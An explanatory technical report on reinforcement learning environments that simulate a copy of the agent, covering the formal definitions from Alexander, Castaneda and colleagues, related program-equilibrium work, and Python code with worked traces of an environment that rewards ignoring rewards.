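# Reinforcement learning environments that simulate the agent: how they work, what they can test, and what their scores mean

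## What ordinary reinforcement learning environments cannot see

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting and receiving rewards. The agent interacts with an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot arm or a pair of coins. In an ordinary environment, the rewards depend on what the agent does. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) describes a wider class, called extended environments, which also contain a copy of the agent that they can run. An extended environment can run the copy in a situation the agent never met and base the agent's rewards on what the copy does there. The paper proposes using these environments to measure self-reflection, which here means acting on considerations of one's own hypothetical behaviour and does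 not imply consciousness.

### A game of three turns

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate the basic vocabulary with a small game. Each turn the environment tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses how many will land heads: 0, 1 or 2. A right guess wins both coins, so a dollar, and a wrong guess wins nothing. The player is the agent and the guess is its action. What comes back has two parts, an observation (the number of heads) and a reward ($1 or $0), and the two together make up a percept. The environment also opens the exchange with a percept that carries no news, say zero heads and $0. A run might then go like this:

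| Turn | Action (guess) | Observation (heads) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | $0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | $1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | $1 |

The history is the sequence of all percepts and actions so far. At the third guess it consists of the opening percept, a guess of 1, two heads and $0, another guess of 1, one head and $1. A policy is a rule that takes any such history and returns the next action, or a probability for each action. Legg and Hutter define the agent as this rule and nothing more. "Always guess 1" is a policy, and it is the best one if the coins are fair. Exactly one head turns up half the time, so this policy earns an average of 50 cents a turn, compared with 25 cents for always guessing 0 or always guessing 2. A more elaborate policy would count the heads and change its guess if the coins looked biased. A learner is simply an agent whose next action depends on a long stretch of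 its history.

Researchers score an agent by its total reward or by its average reward per turn. They often discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.95 per turn, a reward of 0.7 ten turns away counts as about 0.42.

A policy also has to cover histories that never come up, and even a toy game has many of them. Given the opening percept, only one history is possible at the first guess. Each turn allows three guesses and three results, so there are 9 possible histories at the second guess and 81 at the third. A complete policy for three turns therefore has 91 entries, and one run of the game uses three of them.

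### Only what has happened counts

Legg and Hutter define the environment much as they define the agent, as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next percept, given the history so far. The rule may involve chance and facts that the agent never observes directly, such as a bias in the coins. But it depends on the agent only through the actions already in the history, so the other 88 entries of the agent's policy cannot affect the outcome.

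Suppose a second agent also guesses 1, but would switch to 2 if the first two tosses both came up double heads. This did not happen in the run above, so the two agents make the same guesses and collect the same $2. An ordinary environment can respond to the difference between them only in a run where the first two tosses actually come up double heads.

Legg and Hutter remark that their framework lets one test an agent in any way by fully defining the environment. That seems right for tests of what an agent does in the situations it meets, but it leaves out tests whose results are meant to depend on what the agent would have done in a situation it did not meet.

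Recent definitions of an environment keep the 2007 restriction. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) makes deliberately light assumptions, but still defines an environment as a function from histories that end in an action to probabilities over the next observation. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims to place as few constraints on the environment as possible and uses the same kind of function. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same notions of history, policy and reward to language models, with actions that consist mainly of text tokens.

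An ordinary environment can predict the agent to some extent from its past actions. For example, if the agent has guessed 1 on the last twenty turns, the environment can treat it as an agent that guesses 1. This rule fits the ordinary definition because it depends only on the history. But the prediction is an extrapolation from past actions, and the agent's policy may differ from it. On the first turn there are no past actions to extrapolate from, and in a situation unlike any before, past actions may be a poor guide.

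### The obstacle course

Alexander and colleagues use an obstacle course to introduce a kind of test that ordinary environments lack. In the ordinary version, spikes appear if the runner steps on a button on the floor. A runner who spends enough time on the course will learn this. In the version they call "oracular", there is no button, and spikes appear if the runner would have stepped on a button had there been one.

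Two runners can take exactly the same path through the oracular course even though only one of them meets spikes. No record of their movements would explain why, because the difference lies in how each would have behaved in a room that neither entered. The two coin-guessers also differed in an unused entry of the policy, but here that entry determines the reward.

The authors argue that to an agent which does not reflect on itself, such responses "would often seem random and unpredictable". They would not seem random to a runner with a fixed habit of stepping on every button. It would meet spikes every time, and could predict them without having any idea what would make them stop. The spikes would look more random to a runner that is still learning. Its inclination to step on buttons shifts from day to day, perhaps because of rewards it received somewhere else, and the spikes come and go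 with that inclination while the path stays the same.

### Why rewinding is no substitute

One could try to get the same effect with ordinary tools by rewinding the environment, since most environments are computer programs. *First return, then explore* (2020) describes Go-Explore, a family of algorithms that keeps an archive of visited game states, returns to a promising one (for instance by restoring the simulator's saved state) and explores from there. Similarly, one could let the runner enter the room with a button in it, note whether the runner steps on the button, rewind the course, set the spikes accordingly, and send the runner through the same room without the button.

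Alexander and colleagues answer that the agent still remembers the first path after the environment is rewound, and that this memory may change what it does on the second.

The experimenter wants two entries from the agent's policy, the action it takes when a given history is followed by a room with a button and the action it takes when the same history is followed by a room without one. Rewinding gives the first, but the second action it produces comes from a longer history, which includes the button room, whatever the agent did there, and then the empty room. If the agent learns, its visit to the button room may also have changed the value table or neural network it uses to compute its actions.

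Swapping the order does not help. If the agent goes through the empty room first, its behaviour there is genuine, but the agent later tested with the button has already been through that room. The answer also comes too late to decide whether spikes should have appeared on the first pass. The paper's alternative is to send the true agent down the real path immediately while running a copy down the other path, out of the agent's sight. The copy may learn from its trip without changing the true agent.

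The experimenter could remove the contamination by rewinding the agent too, wiping its memory of the button room. But this requires saving the agent, restoring it, and running it on a chosen input, and an environment that can do those things has the same power over the agent as an extended environment. The argument therefore shows only that the agent must be rewound too, which the ordinary definition of an environment doesn't provide for.

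Simulation in the opposite direction is routine. Many agents plan by trying out moves in a simulation of their environment before making one. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of general reinforcement learning agents, gives its environments functions that save and load their internal state, so that an agent's planner can run counterfactual simulations and then reset the environment models it used. Alexander and colleagues call the extended environment the dual of such a planner. The mathematical definitions do not seem to favour either direction. Abel and colleagues point out that agents and environments are symmetric under their definitions, since swapping the set of actions with the set of observations turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. This suggests that an environment modelling its agent makes as much sense as an agent modelling its environment.

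### The box, and the case for self-reflection

The paper uses an analogy to explain why performance in extended environments should have anything to do with self-reflection. Imagine a game with a box whose contents change from one playthrough to the next. The player may look inside without penalty, and looking doesn't affect the game. Because the rules depend on what is in the box, the player has a reason to look.

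In an extended environment, they say, the player takes the place of the box. The environment "looks into" the player by simulating a copy, and adjusts its rules to what the copy does. So an agent built to do well in such environments has a reason to examine itself, just as the player has a reason to open the box. The argument assumes that doing well usually requires attention to whatever the environment's outputs depend on, which in extended environments includes the agent's hypothetical behaviour. The authors therefore conclude that an agent cannot do well on average across many such environments without some self-reflection.

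This argument is informal, and the authors don't claim to have proved it. The premise is qualified by "usually" and the conclusion by "on average", so an agent could still do well in any particular environment through luck or a habit that happens to suit it. The analogy is also loose in a way that seems important, because opening the box is a free move in the game, while examining oneself is not among the actions that an environment offers. An agent with reason to examine itself can do so only if its designer built in a way for it to work out its own response to an input it has not received, and that computation takes time and memory.

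Alexander and colleagues later softened their wording. In the 2021 preprint, they wrote that the agent "is incentivized to examine itself". In the version they posted in January 2022, they wrote that an agent designed for extended environments "could gain an advantage" by doing so. The later wording is easier to defend because it doesn't suggest that a standard agent will respond to the incentive.

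### From a battery of tests to an abstract measure

The first preprint is dated 13 October 2021. Samuel Alexander, Kevin Compher and Oscar Martinez listed the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission as their affiliation, and Michael Castaneda listed KX, a data-software company. Their aim at this stage was "empirically estimating" how self-reflective an agent is, by running it through 25 extended environments and averaging the results. They released the environments with the paper as an open-source library. They said that because the library was the first of its kind, they had not tried to optimise the selection and had picked environments that were interesting in their own right.

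The January 2022 version keeps this aim. The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* received the paper on 21 July 2022 and published it on 3 November. In the journal version, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2022) kept the title but changed the proposal. The preprints' abstracts say that one can estimate an agent's self-reflection numerically by running it through a battery of environments. The journal abstract is more cautiously worded. It says that an agent's weighted average reward across the space of all extended environments that meet certain conditions of good behaviour "could be considered a way of measuring" its self-reflection. The proposal thus changed from a score that anyone could compute with the library to a quantity defined over infinitely many environments.

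The journal abstract also narrows the claim about a simple modification of standard agents, which all three versions present and test. The preprints' abstracts say that the modification "experimentally seems to increase self-reflection". The journal abstract says only that it seems to increase the performance of some standard agents in a certain type of extended environment. This describes a gain in reward and leaves open whether the gain amounts to self-reflection.

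## The formal definition, and what it adds

All three versions of the paper rest on one change to the standard definitions. An ordinary environment is a function, μ, that takes a history ending in an action and returns the next percept. An extended environment takes two inputs, the agent itself and a history ending in an action, and it too returns the next percept. The agent, π, is the same kind of function in both cases: it takes a history ending in a percept and returns an action. Alexander and colleagues first state these definitions without any randomness, to keep the mathematics simple. Write x₁, x₂ and so on for the percepts, y₁, y₂ and so on for the actions, and ⟨⟩ for the empty history. The two kinds of run then begin like this:

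| Step | Ordinary environment | Extended environment |
|---|---|---|
| First percept | x₁ = μ(⟨⟩) | x₁ = μ(π, ⟨⟩) |
| First action | y₁ = π(x₁) | y₁ = π(x₁) |
| Second percept | x₂ = μ(x₁y₁) | x₂ = μ(π, x₁y₁) |
| Second action | y₂ = π(x₁y₁x₂) | y₂ = π(x₁y₁x₂) |

The columns differ only in the rows for percepts, so any agent written for ordinary environments will run in an extended one without modification. It still receives percepts and returns actions, and its input doesn't indicate that a copy of it is running elsewhere. Every ordinary environment is also an extended environment, one that ignores its first input. Existing ways of scoring agents therefore carry over, including the weighted average over all environments that the paper adapts for its own measure.

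In the oracular obstacle course, for example, the environment takes a history that ends with an empty room, swaps the last observation for a room with a button, and evaluates π on the result. An ordinary environment can make the same swap, but it can't evaluate π because it doesn't have access to it.

Since π is the whole function, the environment can evaluate it on any history, including ones the run never reaches. But the environment has no access to how π is programmed. If two programs return the same action for every history, they are the same agent under this definition, and every extended environment must treat them alike.

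### Why the history is redundant

An extended environment does not strictly need its second input, the history, because it can reconstruct it from the agent and the number of turns so far. It computes the opening percept, evaluates π on it to get the first action, uses both to compute the second percept, and continues to the current turn. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the history superfluous, but they keep it because it matches the intuition better and makes the similarity to the ordinary definition clear.

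The record is redundant only if everything is deterministic. If the coins in the guessing game are really random, knowing the player's policy doesn't reveal how the last toss landed, so the environment needs the record.

Once the agent π is fixed, the next percept depends only on the history, so the extended environment is an ordinary one for that agent. A programmer could write π's entire program into an ordinary environment and get the same run, so no single run can show that an environment is extended. If another agent replaces π, the ordinary environment would still simulate π, while the extended environment would simulate the new agent.

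This lets us state the authors' claim about unpredictability more precisely. An agent that treats an extended environment as ordinary won't necessarily go wrong, because there is always an ordinary environment that fits everything it observes. But that environment's rule may contain the agent's own program, which for a neural network could mean millions of numbers. Inferring such a rule from rewards alone would be very hard. An agent that could recognise the rule as its own policy would have an easier time, since it could just evaluate that policy.

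### Possible and impossible histories

A history is possible for a deterministic agent if and only if every action in it is the one the agent would have taken at that point. The percepts can't make a history impossible, however strange they are, because some environment could send them.

In the three-turn coin game, a complete policy has 91 entries. A player who always guesses 1 can face only 13 histories, one at the first guess, three at the second and nine at the third, because only the number of heads varies. The other 78 entries cover histories that contain a guess of 0 or 2, which this player never makes. The share of histories the player can face shrinks quickly as the game goes on. At the tenth guess, it can face 19,683 of about 387 million.

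The second player in the earlier example would switch to 2 after two double heads, and this one would not. That history is possible for both players, so the right coin flips would reveal the difference. No sequence of coin flips can produce an impossible history, because the agent's own policy rules it out.

An extended environment can create an impossible history without being designed to. If it changes only the latest percept, as in the obstacle course, the altered history stays possible because every action in it came before the change. Changing an earlier percept can make the history impossible. For example, a player might guess 2 after seeing two heads, and the environment might then edit the record to show no heads but keep the guess. If the player would have guessed 1 after seeing no heads, the edited record contains an action it would not have taken.

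Alexander and colleagues call two agents traditionally equivalent if they act alike on every history that is possible for them. Checking either agent's possible histories is enough, because the two agents share them. Both respond to any first percept with the same action, so they can reach the same histories at the second turn, where they again act alike, and so on.

Traditionally equivalent agents get identical results in every ordinary environment. The environment sends both agents the same opening percept, since it has no information about either yet. Both respond with the same action. The history is then the same in both runs, so the environment sends the same second percept, and so on for every later turn.

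The converse also holds for deterministic agents, so two of them are traditionally equivalent exactly when no ordinary environment can distinguish them. Suppose two deterministic agents are not traditionally equivalent, and take the shortest possible history on which they act differently. An ordinary environment can send the percepts of that history in order, whatever the agent does, and then give a reward of 1 for the first agent's next action and 0 for any other. Both agents will follow the history to its end, because they act the same on all shorter histories, and will then take different actions and receive different rewards.

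Randomness blurs the distinction. Many learning agents occasionally take a random action to explore. If every action has some chance of being taken on every turn, no history is impossible, although many are extremely unlikely.

### Two agents that only an extended environment can separate

Alexander and colleagues prove that an extended environment can distinguish agents that are traditionally equivalent. The proof needs only two simple agents. One always takes action a, and the other does the same except on a single history that is impossible for it.

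Let b be a second action and x a percept with a reward of 0. The exceptional history can be "x, then b, then x", in which the agent has already taken b once.

| History | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| x | a | a |
| x, a, x | a | a |
| x, b, x | a | b |
| any other | a | a |

Both agents take action *a* first, so neither can reach the third row. They are traditionally equivalent, and no ordinary environment can give them different rewards.

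Now take an extended environment that evaluates the agent on "x, b, x" before sending the first percept. That percept carries a reward of 1 if the result is action a, and 0 otherwise. All later rewards are 0. The first agent gets a total of 1 and the second gets 0, even though both always take action a, in this environment and every other.

So an extended environment can base rewards on behaviour that could never occur. This goes further than the obstacle course, where the runner might eventually enter a room with a button and an observer would see what it does. In the example with a and b, an observer could watch both agents in every ordinary environment and never find the difference between them.

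The proposition concerns what an environment can detect and doesn't rank the two agents. If the environment rewarded b instead of a, the second agent would get the reward of 1. Neither agent examines itself, since both are fixed rules. The extra reward goes to whichever agent happens to have the right entry in an unused part of its policy.

An agent's behaviour on impossible histories matters only if something in its surroundings responds to it, which may happen in an extended environment. Scoring this behaviour may seem strange, because the agent never experiences an impossible history, so ordinary training never rewards or punishes what it does there. The behaviour is a by-product of how the agent's program handles unfamiliar input, but it is still a definite fact about the program, and anyone with a copy can find it out.

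### When the agent simulates the environment

An agent designed to do well in an extended environment might try to predict its rewards by running a model of the environment. This can lead to an endless loop. The environment runs a copy of the agent, which chooses its action by running a model of the environment, which runs another copy of the agent, and so on. Each program has to wait for the one it runs to finish, so none of them ever produces an action or a percept.

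Alexander and colleagues do not discuss this loop, but their definitions exclude it. An agent is a function that returns an action for every history. The 2022 version also uses computable agents, whose actions a program can always work out in a finite number of steps. A program that falls into the loop is not a computable agent, because for at least one history it never returns an action. When the environment runs a copy of a computable agent, the copy always returns an action. The environment therefore finishes computing each percept, provided it runs the copy only a finite number of times and the rest of its work is finite.

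The agent's designer is thus responsible for making sure that the program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can check this correctly for every program. The condition is easy to meet for most agents in use. Looking up a value in a table or passing an input once through a neural network takes a limited number of steps, and Alexander and colleagues note that a practical agent's action function often has a bounded or even constant running time.

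The condition also allows agents that consult their own policy. An agent can safely work out what it would have done on shorter histories, because a history can be shortened only finitely many times before it reaches the opening percept. A problem arises when the action for one history depends on the action for that same history, or on a chain of histories that never gets shorter.

### Two programs that run each other

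Game theorists have studied a more symmetrical form of this problem. In a program game, each player submits a program to act for them, and each program receives the source code of the others. An extended environment receives the agent but gives it only percepts.

The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so in the ordinary one-shot game both defect and get 1. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a program that cooperates if the other player's program has identical text and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both get 2. If one submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so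 neither has a reason to switch.

These programs avoid the endless loop because they compare texts instead of running each other. Tennenholtz's programming language has no loops, so every program in it halts. For other languages, he requires that a program reach an action regardless of what the other players submit, much like the condition on computable agents.

But this arrangement breaks easily. As Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, two versions of the program will defect on each other even if the difference between them is trivial. A program that runs its opponent doesn't have this weakness, because it responds to what the opponent does and not to how it is written. In this respect it resembles an extended environment. But it brings back the loop, since the opponent may also be running the program.

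*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a simple solution. Its program cooperates immediately with some small probability, ε, and otherwise does whatever the opponent's program does against it. Suppose both players submit this program with ε set to 0.05. The first program has a 5% chance of cooperating immediately. Otherwise it runs the second program, which has the same 5% chance and otherwise runs the first program again, so each new level has a 5% chance of being the last.

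The chain goes beyond k programs with probability 0.95^k. It involves 20 programs on average and goes beyond 100 in about 0.6% of cases. An infinite chain has probability zero. The last program in the chain cooperates, so the program that ran it cooperates too, and so on back to the first program. Two such programs therefore always cooperate with each other. Oesterheld compares the rule to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

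A program that always defects can exploit this rule only slightly. With ε at 0.05, it gets 3 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.10, compared with 2 for a player who submits Oesterheld's program. A smaller ε would reduce the defector's gain but lengthen the chain, whose average length is 1/ε.

Other researchers have avoided the loop in other ways. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues used programs that prove things about their opponent instead of running it. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) describes a program of this type that defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of this program cooperate with each other. Unlike Oesterheld's rule, which occasionally cooperates with an opponent that defects, programs like those of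 Barasz and colleagues never do. But Cooper and colleagues observe that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, whereas one can simply run it. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* lets the players submit more general programs and reduces their payoffs according to the computation time they use, so a program that ran for ever would earn nothing.

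An agent in an extended environment could use Oesterheld's method. On each turn, it would return a default action with a small probability and otherwise run its model of the environment, which includes the agent itself. It would then return an action with probability 1, which is slightly weaker than always returning one, and the deterministic definitions would not cover it because it uses randomness.

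A fixed limit, say ten levels of simulation, would guarantee an answer, but the copy inside the agent's model would have only nine levels left, while the copy that the real environment runs would have ten. The agent would therefore be predicting the environment's response to a slightly different agent. The random rule avoids this mismatch because the chance of stopping is ε at every level, so every copy follows the same rule as the original.

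The device works less well if the environment runs the agent more than once per turn. Cooper and colleagues describe the same difficulty in three-player games, where each program has to simulate two others. If it simulates each with probability 1 − ε, every simulation leads on average to 2 − 2ε new ones. When ε is 0.05, that average is 1.9, so the expected number of simulations at the tenth level is above 600, and the simulations may never end.

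Their solution is to choose the depth first. Each program draws a number of levels at random and acts at once if the number is zero. Otherwise it simulates the other programs, controlling the random numbers they receive so that they start from a lower level. The simulations therefore can't go deeper than the number drawn at the top. When all the programs share a source of random numbers, Cooper and colleagues show that this method can support any achievable outcome that gives each player strictly more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. Without a shared source, they prove that programs which simulate each other can't reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's text comparison can.

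In the version with shared random numbers, a simulated program can't determine how many levels lie above it, so it can't determine that it is a simulation. A copy in an extended environment may be able to. If the environment runs it on an impossible history, the copy can compare the recorded actions with its own policy and find one it would never have taken. The reality check, which modifies an agent to repeat one fixed action on such histories, relies on this comparison.

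## How to build such an environment in code

A program that followed the formal definition literally would give the agent its entire history before every action. That history grows by one percept each turn, so over 100,000 turns the agent would read about 5 billion percepts. An environment that also ran a copy of the agent on an altered history each turn would double the total. Alexander and colleagues first wrote their library more or less this way. They rewrote it because it was slow and standard agents need many turns to learn anything.

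### Acting and training

Practical learning programs keep a summary of their history in memory and update it as they go, rather than rereading the whole history. A Q-learner, for example, keeps a table that estimates how much reward will follow each action, given each observation. Other agents keep the weights of a neural network.

Such an agent has two basic operations, acting and training. When it acts, it takes the current observation and returns an action, using its memory without changing it. When it trains, it takes a record of one turn (the previous observation, the action, the reward and the next observation) and updates its memory, which is the only way past rewards influence its actions.

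This makes the agent fast, but the environment can no longer compute the agent's response to a hypothetical history by passing that history in as input. It has to add the events to the agent's memory, one training step at a time. Training the true agent on events that never happened would change it, and the environment is supposed to leave it unchanged.

Alexander and colleagues solve this by giving the environment the agent's class. In Python, a class is a template from which a program can make any number of separate objects, called instances. The environment uses the class to make an untrained copy of the agent, which it can then train on any events. The true agent is another instance of the same class, with its own memory. Many standard agents are already written as classes, including those in Stable Baselines3, an open-source collection of reinforcement learning algorithms, so their developers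 need to do little extra work.

The copies start untrained, so the comparison is fair only if the true agent does too. If the true agent was already trained elsewhere, its class has to create instances with the same training.

A class also lets the environment observe how the agent's program runs, while the formal definition covers only which actions it returns. One environment in the library uses Python's debugger to count the steps an agent takes to choose an action and rewards agents that choose quickly, so two programs with identical policies can earn different rewards.

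### An environment that rewards ignoring rewards

The library's simplest example is an environment called IgnoreRewards. After each action, it computes what the agent would have done with the same history but every reward set to 0. The agent gets +1 if its actual action matches that one, and −1 otherwise. In the notation used earlier, if x′ is the percept x with its reward set to 0, the agent gets +1 for its nth action when yₙ = π(x′₁y₁…x′ₙ). The observation never changes, so only the actions and rewards vary.

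The code needs a single copy of the agent. This is a condensed version with the names changed:

```python
class RewardIgnoringEnvironment:
    def __init__(self, AgentClass):
        self.copy = AgentClass()           # make an untrained copy

    def start(self):
        return 0                           # opening observation

    def step(self, action):
        copy_action = self.copy.act(0)
        reward = 1 if copy_action == action else -1
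        self.copy.train(0, action, 0, 0)   # the third value is the reward
        return reward, 0                   # reward and next observation
```

The second-to-last line trains the copy on the turn that has just taken place, using the true agent's action but a reward of 0. The copy therefore always has the same experience as the true agent, except that its rewards are all 0. A separate loop runs the game and trains the true agent with the real reward.

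We can trace the code with a very simple learning agent. It has two actions, 0 and 1, and keeps a number for each, starting at 0.5. It takes the action with the higher number, or action 0 if the numbers are equal. When it trains, it replaces the number for the action it took with the reward that followed.

```python
class Learner:
    def __init__(self):
        self.value = [0.5, 0.5]

    def act(self, obs):
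        return 0 if self.value[0] >= self.value[1] else 1

    def train(self, obs, action, reward, next_obs):
        self.value[action] = reward

env = RewardIgnoringEnvironment(Learner)   # receives the class
agent = Learner()                          # the true agent
obs = env.start()
for turn in range(5):
    action = agent.act(obs)
    reward, next_obs = env.step(action)
    agent.train(obs, action, reward, next_obs)
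    obs = next_obs
```

The first five turns go as follows. Each pair of numbers shows the values for actions 0 and 1 just before the turn.

| Turn | True agent's values | True agent's action | Copy's values | Copy's action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 2 | 1, 0.5 | 0 | 0, 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1, 0.5 | 1 | 0, 0.5 | 1 | +1 |
| 4 | −1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | −1 |
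| 5 | −1, −1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | +1 |

On turn 1 the agent and the copy are identical, so their actions match. The true agent then trains on a reward of 1 and the copy on a reward of 0. On turn 2 the true agent repeats action 0 because it was rewarded, while the copy tries action 1, whose starting value of 0.5 is now higher than action 0's value of 0. The actions differ, so the agent gets −1. By turn 5 both of the true agent's values are −1, and it goes back to action 0. The copy also takes action 0, and their actions match on every turn from then on.

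Turn 2 also gives the copy an impossible history. The copy chose action 1, but the environment trains it as if it had taken action 0, because the true agent took action 0. From turn 3 onwards, the copy's memory contains an action that this agent would not have taken in a world without rewards. The formal definition has the same feature, since it changes the rewards but keeps the actions.

### The apparent paradox

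Alexander and colleagues say this environment seems paradoxical. Suppose an agent guesses the rule and starts ignoring rewards on purpose, for as long as they fit its guess. Does it ignore rewards or not? They sum up the puzzle as "I ignore rewards because I'm rewarded for doing so."

Suppose this agent always takes action 1 while its guess seems to hold, and otherwise falls back on ordinary learning. Under the formal rule, the environment checks what the agent would do if every reward had been 0. The guess doesn't predict all zeros, so the agent would have dropped it and gone back to learning. If learning from zeros leads it to action 0, the true agent gets −1 for taking action 1, and its guess then fails in reality too. The agent ignores rewards only while they seem to fit its guess, so its behavior still depends on them, and the environment responds to that dependence whenever it changes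 the action.

An agent that always ignores its rewards gets +1 every turn. It can take action 0 every time, or it can erase the rewards from its history and apply a fixed rule to what is left, which works because erasing them twice has the same effect as erasing them once. A programmer might write such an agent to score well in this environment, but that is the programmer's reason and not the agent's, since the agent would act the same way whatever rewards it received.

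The small learner in the trace gets +1 every turn from turn 5, even though it still responds to rewards. It keeps choosing action 0 because that action has been rewarded, while the copy chooses action 0 because its two values are tied. The environment compares only the actions, so it cannot distinguish an agent that ignores rewards from one that responds to them and ends up choosing the same actions.

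Doing well in this environment is also a strange goal for a learning agent. Alexander and colleagues cite a proof by Samuel Alexander and Marcus Hutter that agents which ignore rewards score 0 on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, provided the underlying model of computation is unbiased in a certain sense. An agent built to do well in ordinary environments has to use its rewards, and using them can lower its score in this one.

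### Three readings of one phrase

"Reward the agent for ignoring rewards" is ambiguous in English. Alexander and colleagues consider it a strength of their approach that writing the environment in code requires choosing one meaning. The library contains three versions. The version above sets all rewards to 0. Another counts only positive rewards as "rewards", not punishments. The most direct way to code this is to train the copy with each +1 changed to 0 and each −1 unchanged.

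The remaining version compares the agent's nth action with the nth action it would take in an environment where every reward is 0. Here the copy has its own run, so it trains on the actions it chose itself and never has an impossible history. Its actions do not depend on anything the true agent does. For the small learner, they are 0, 1 and then 0 forever, and the environment could compute this sequence before the run begins.

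The same learner gets different rewards in the three versions:

| Turn | All rewards set to 0 | Only positive rewards set to 0 | Copy in its own run without rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 5 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The learner also settles on different actions depending on the version. When the copy still receives the punishments, the learner settles on action 1, because both it and the copy train on the −1 that followed action 0 on turn 2. In the other two versions, it settles on action 0. The same phrase can therefore describe three different tests, and an agent's score depends on which one the programmer chose.

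### Histories that grow at the wrong end

IgnoreRewards takes little compute to run because the environment never has to retrain the copy from scratch. Each turn adds one event to the end of the altered history, so one more training step brings the copy up to date. The same method works for the oracular obstacle course from the start of the report. The environment trains the copy on what really happens and, when the room is empty, also gets the copy's action for a room with a button. Acting doesn't change the copy's memory, so the copy can continue as if there had been no button.

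In the first preprint, Alexander and colleagues report that 23 of their 25 environments fit this scheme, though they had feared that many would not. The exceptions were Reverse History and Déjà Vu.

Reverse History rewards the agent for acting as it would if everything so far had happened in the opposite order. To see why this is a problem, compare how the altered histories grow:

| Turn | Real history | Rewards set to 0 | Reversed |
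|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ | x′₁ | x₁ |
| 2 | x₁y₁x₂ | x′₁y₁x′₂ | x₂y₁x₁ |
| 3 | x₁y₁x₂y₂x₃ | x′₁y₁x′₂y₂x′₃ | x₃y₂x₂y₁x₁ |

In the reversed column, new events go at the front. If a copy has already trained on x₂y₁x₁, x₃ and y₂ would have to be inserted before that sequence, but the train method can only add experience at the end.

The order of training wouldn't matter for an agent that kept the average reward for each action, because it would finish with the same averages. But the small learner above keeps only the latest reward for each action. If action 0 earns 1 and then −1, its value ends at −1, and in the opposite order it ends at 1. Neural networks are usually sensitive to order too. An environment has to work with any agent class it receives, so on every turn it must make a fresh copy of the agent and train it on the whole reversed history.

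At turn n the reversed history contains n − 1 actions, so the fresh copy needs n − 1 training steps. Over N turns this comes to N(N − 1)/2 steps. For 100,000 turns, that is about 5 billion steps, compared with about 100,000 for a single running copy.

If one training step takes a millisecond, a run of 100,000 turns takes 100 seconds with the running copy and about 58 days with repeated retraining. In the first preprint, Alexander and colleagues ran each agent for that many turns in each environment and in a variant with the signs of the rewards flipped, and repeated everything five times, on a laptop without a graphics processor. For one agent in one environment, those ten runs would take about 17 minutes with the running copy and about 19 months with retraining.

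Déjà Vu has a similar problem, except that new events go into the middle of the altered history. This would happen, for instance, if an environment compared the agent with a copy that had lived through everything twice. After events a and b, the copy's history would be a, b, a, b. After event c, it would be a, b, c, a, b, c, so the first c would come before events on which the copy had already trained. Saving the copy's state at the halfway point would avoid repeating the first half, but the second half would still get longer every turn, and the total would remain in the billions.

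Retraining from scratch takes little compute if the altered history stays short. An environment that compares the agent with a version that remembers only the last five turns could train a fresh copy on five turns each time, or about 500,000 steps over the same run. Reverse History takes so much compute because the history it has to rebuild keeps growing.

The library still includes Reverse History and Déjà Vu, but marks them as slow and leaves them out of the benchmark. Two other environments replaced them, keeping the total at 25. The journal version drops the count of 23 and says only that some environments, such as Reverse History, apparently have no practical form.

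Reverse History may be hard for the agent as well as for the computer. Alexander and colleagues imagine trying it on a person. An experimenter could reward someone for talking backwards, but this would only teach the person to imitate backward speech. They would still be living forwards and would hear their own voice reversed. The real environment would need a perfect simulation of the person to find out what they would do if time actually ran in reverse. Alexander and colleagues suggest that humans may be unable to do well at this. They don't regard that as a flaw, because they don't want to limit their measure to human levels of self-reflection.

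### When the copy stops being a copy

All of these methods assume that the copy does what the true agent would have done with the same training. This always holds for a mathematical function, but it may fail for a program, because a program's output can also depend on random numbers, the time of day, files on disk or a reply from a remote server.

An agent that flips a coin to choose between two actions ignores rewards, so IgnoreRewards should give it +1 every turn. But if the copy flips its own coin, the two actions match only half the time, and the agent's average reward is 0. Even a little randomness lowers the reward. If an agent always takes action 0, except that on 20% of turns it picks one of the two actions at random, it takes action 1 on 10% of turns. The copy does too, but it makes its random choices independently, so their actions match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, which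 gives an average reward of 0.64. This agent also ignores rewards, and the missing 0.36 comes only from the copy making different random choices.

Alexander and colleagues therefore require agent classes to be semi-deterministic. Two instances with identical training must act identically within the same run of a program, though their behavior may differ between runs.

To fix the problem with random agents, they suggest a shared pool of random numbers. The program generates the pool when it starts, and every instance reads from it instead of drawing its own numbers. For this to work, an instance's position in the pool should depend only on its training. An instance that has trained 40 times, for example, might use the 41st number. If instances moved through the pool each time they acted, an extra query to the copy would put it out of step with the true agent.

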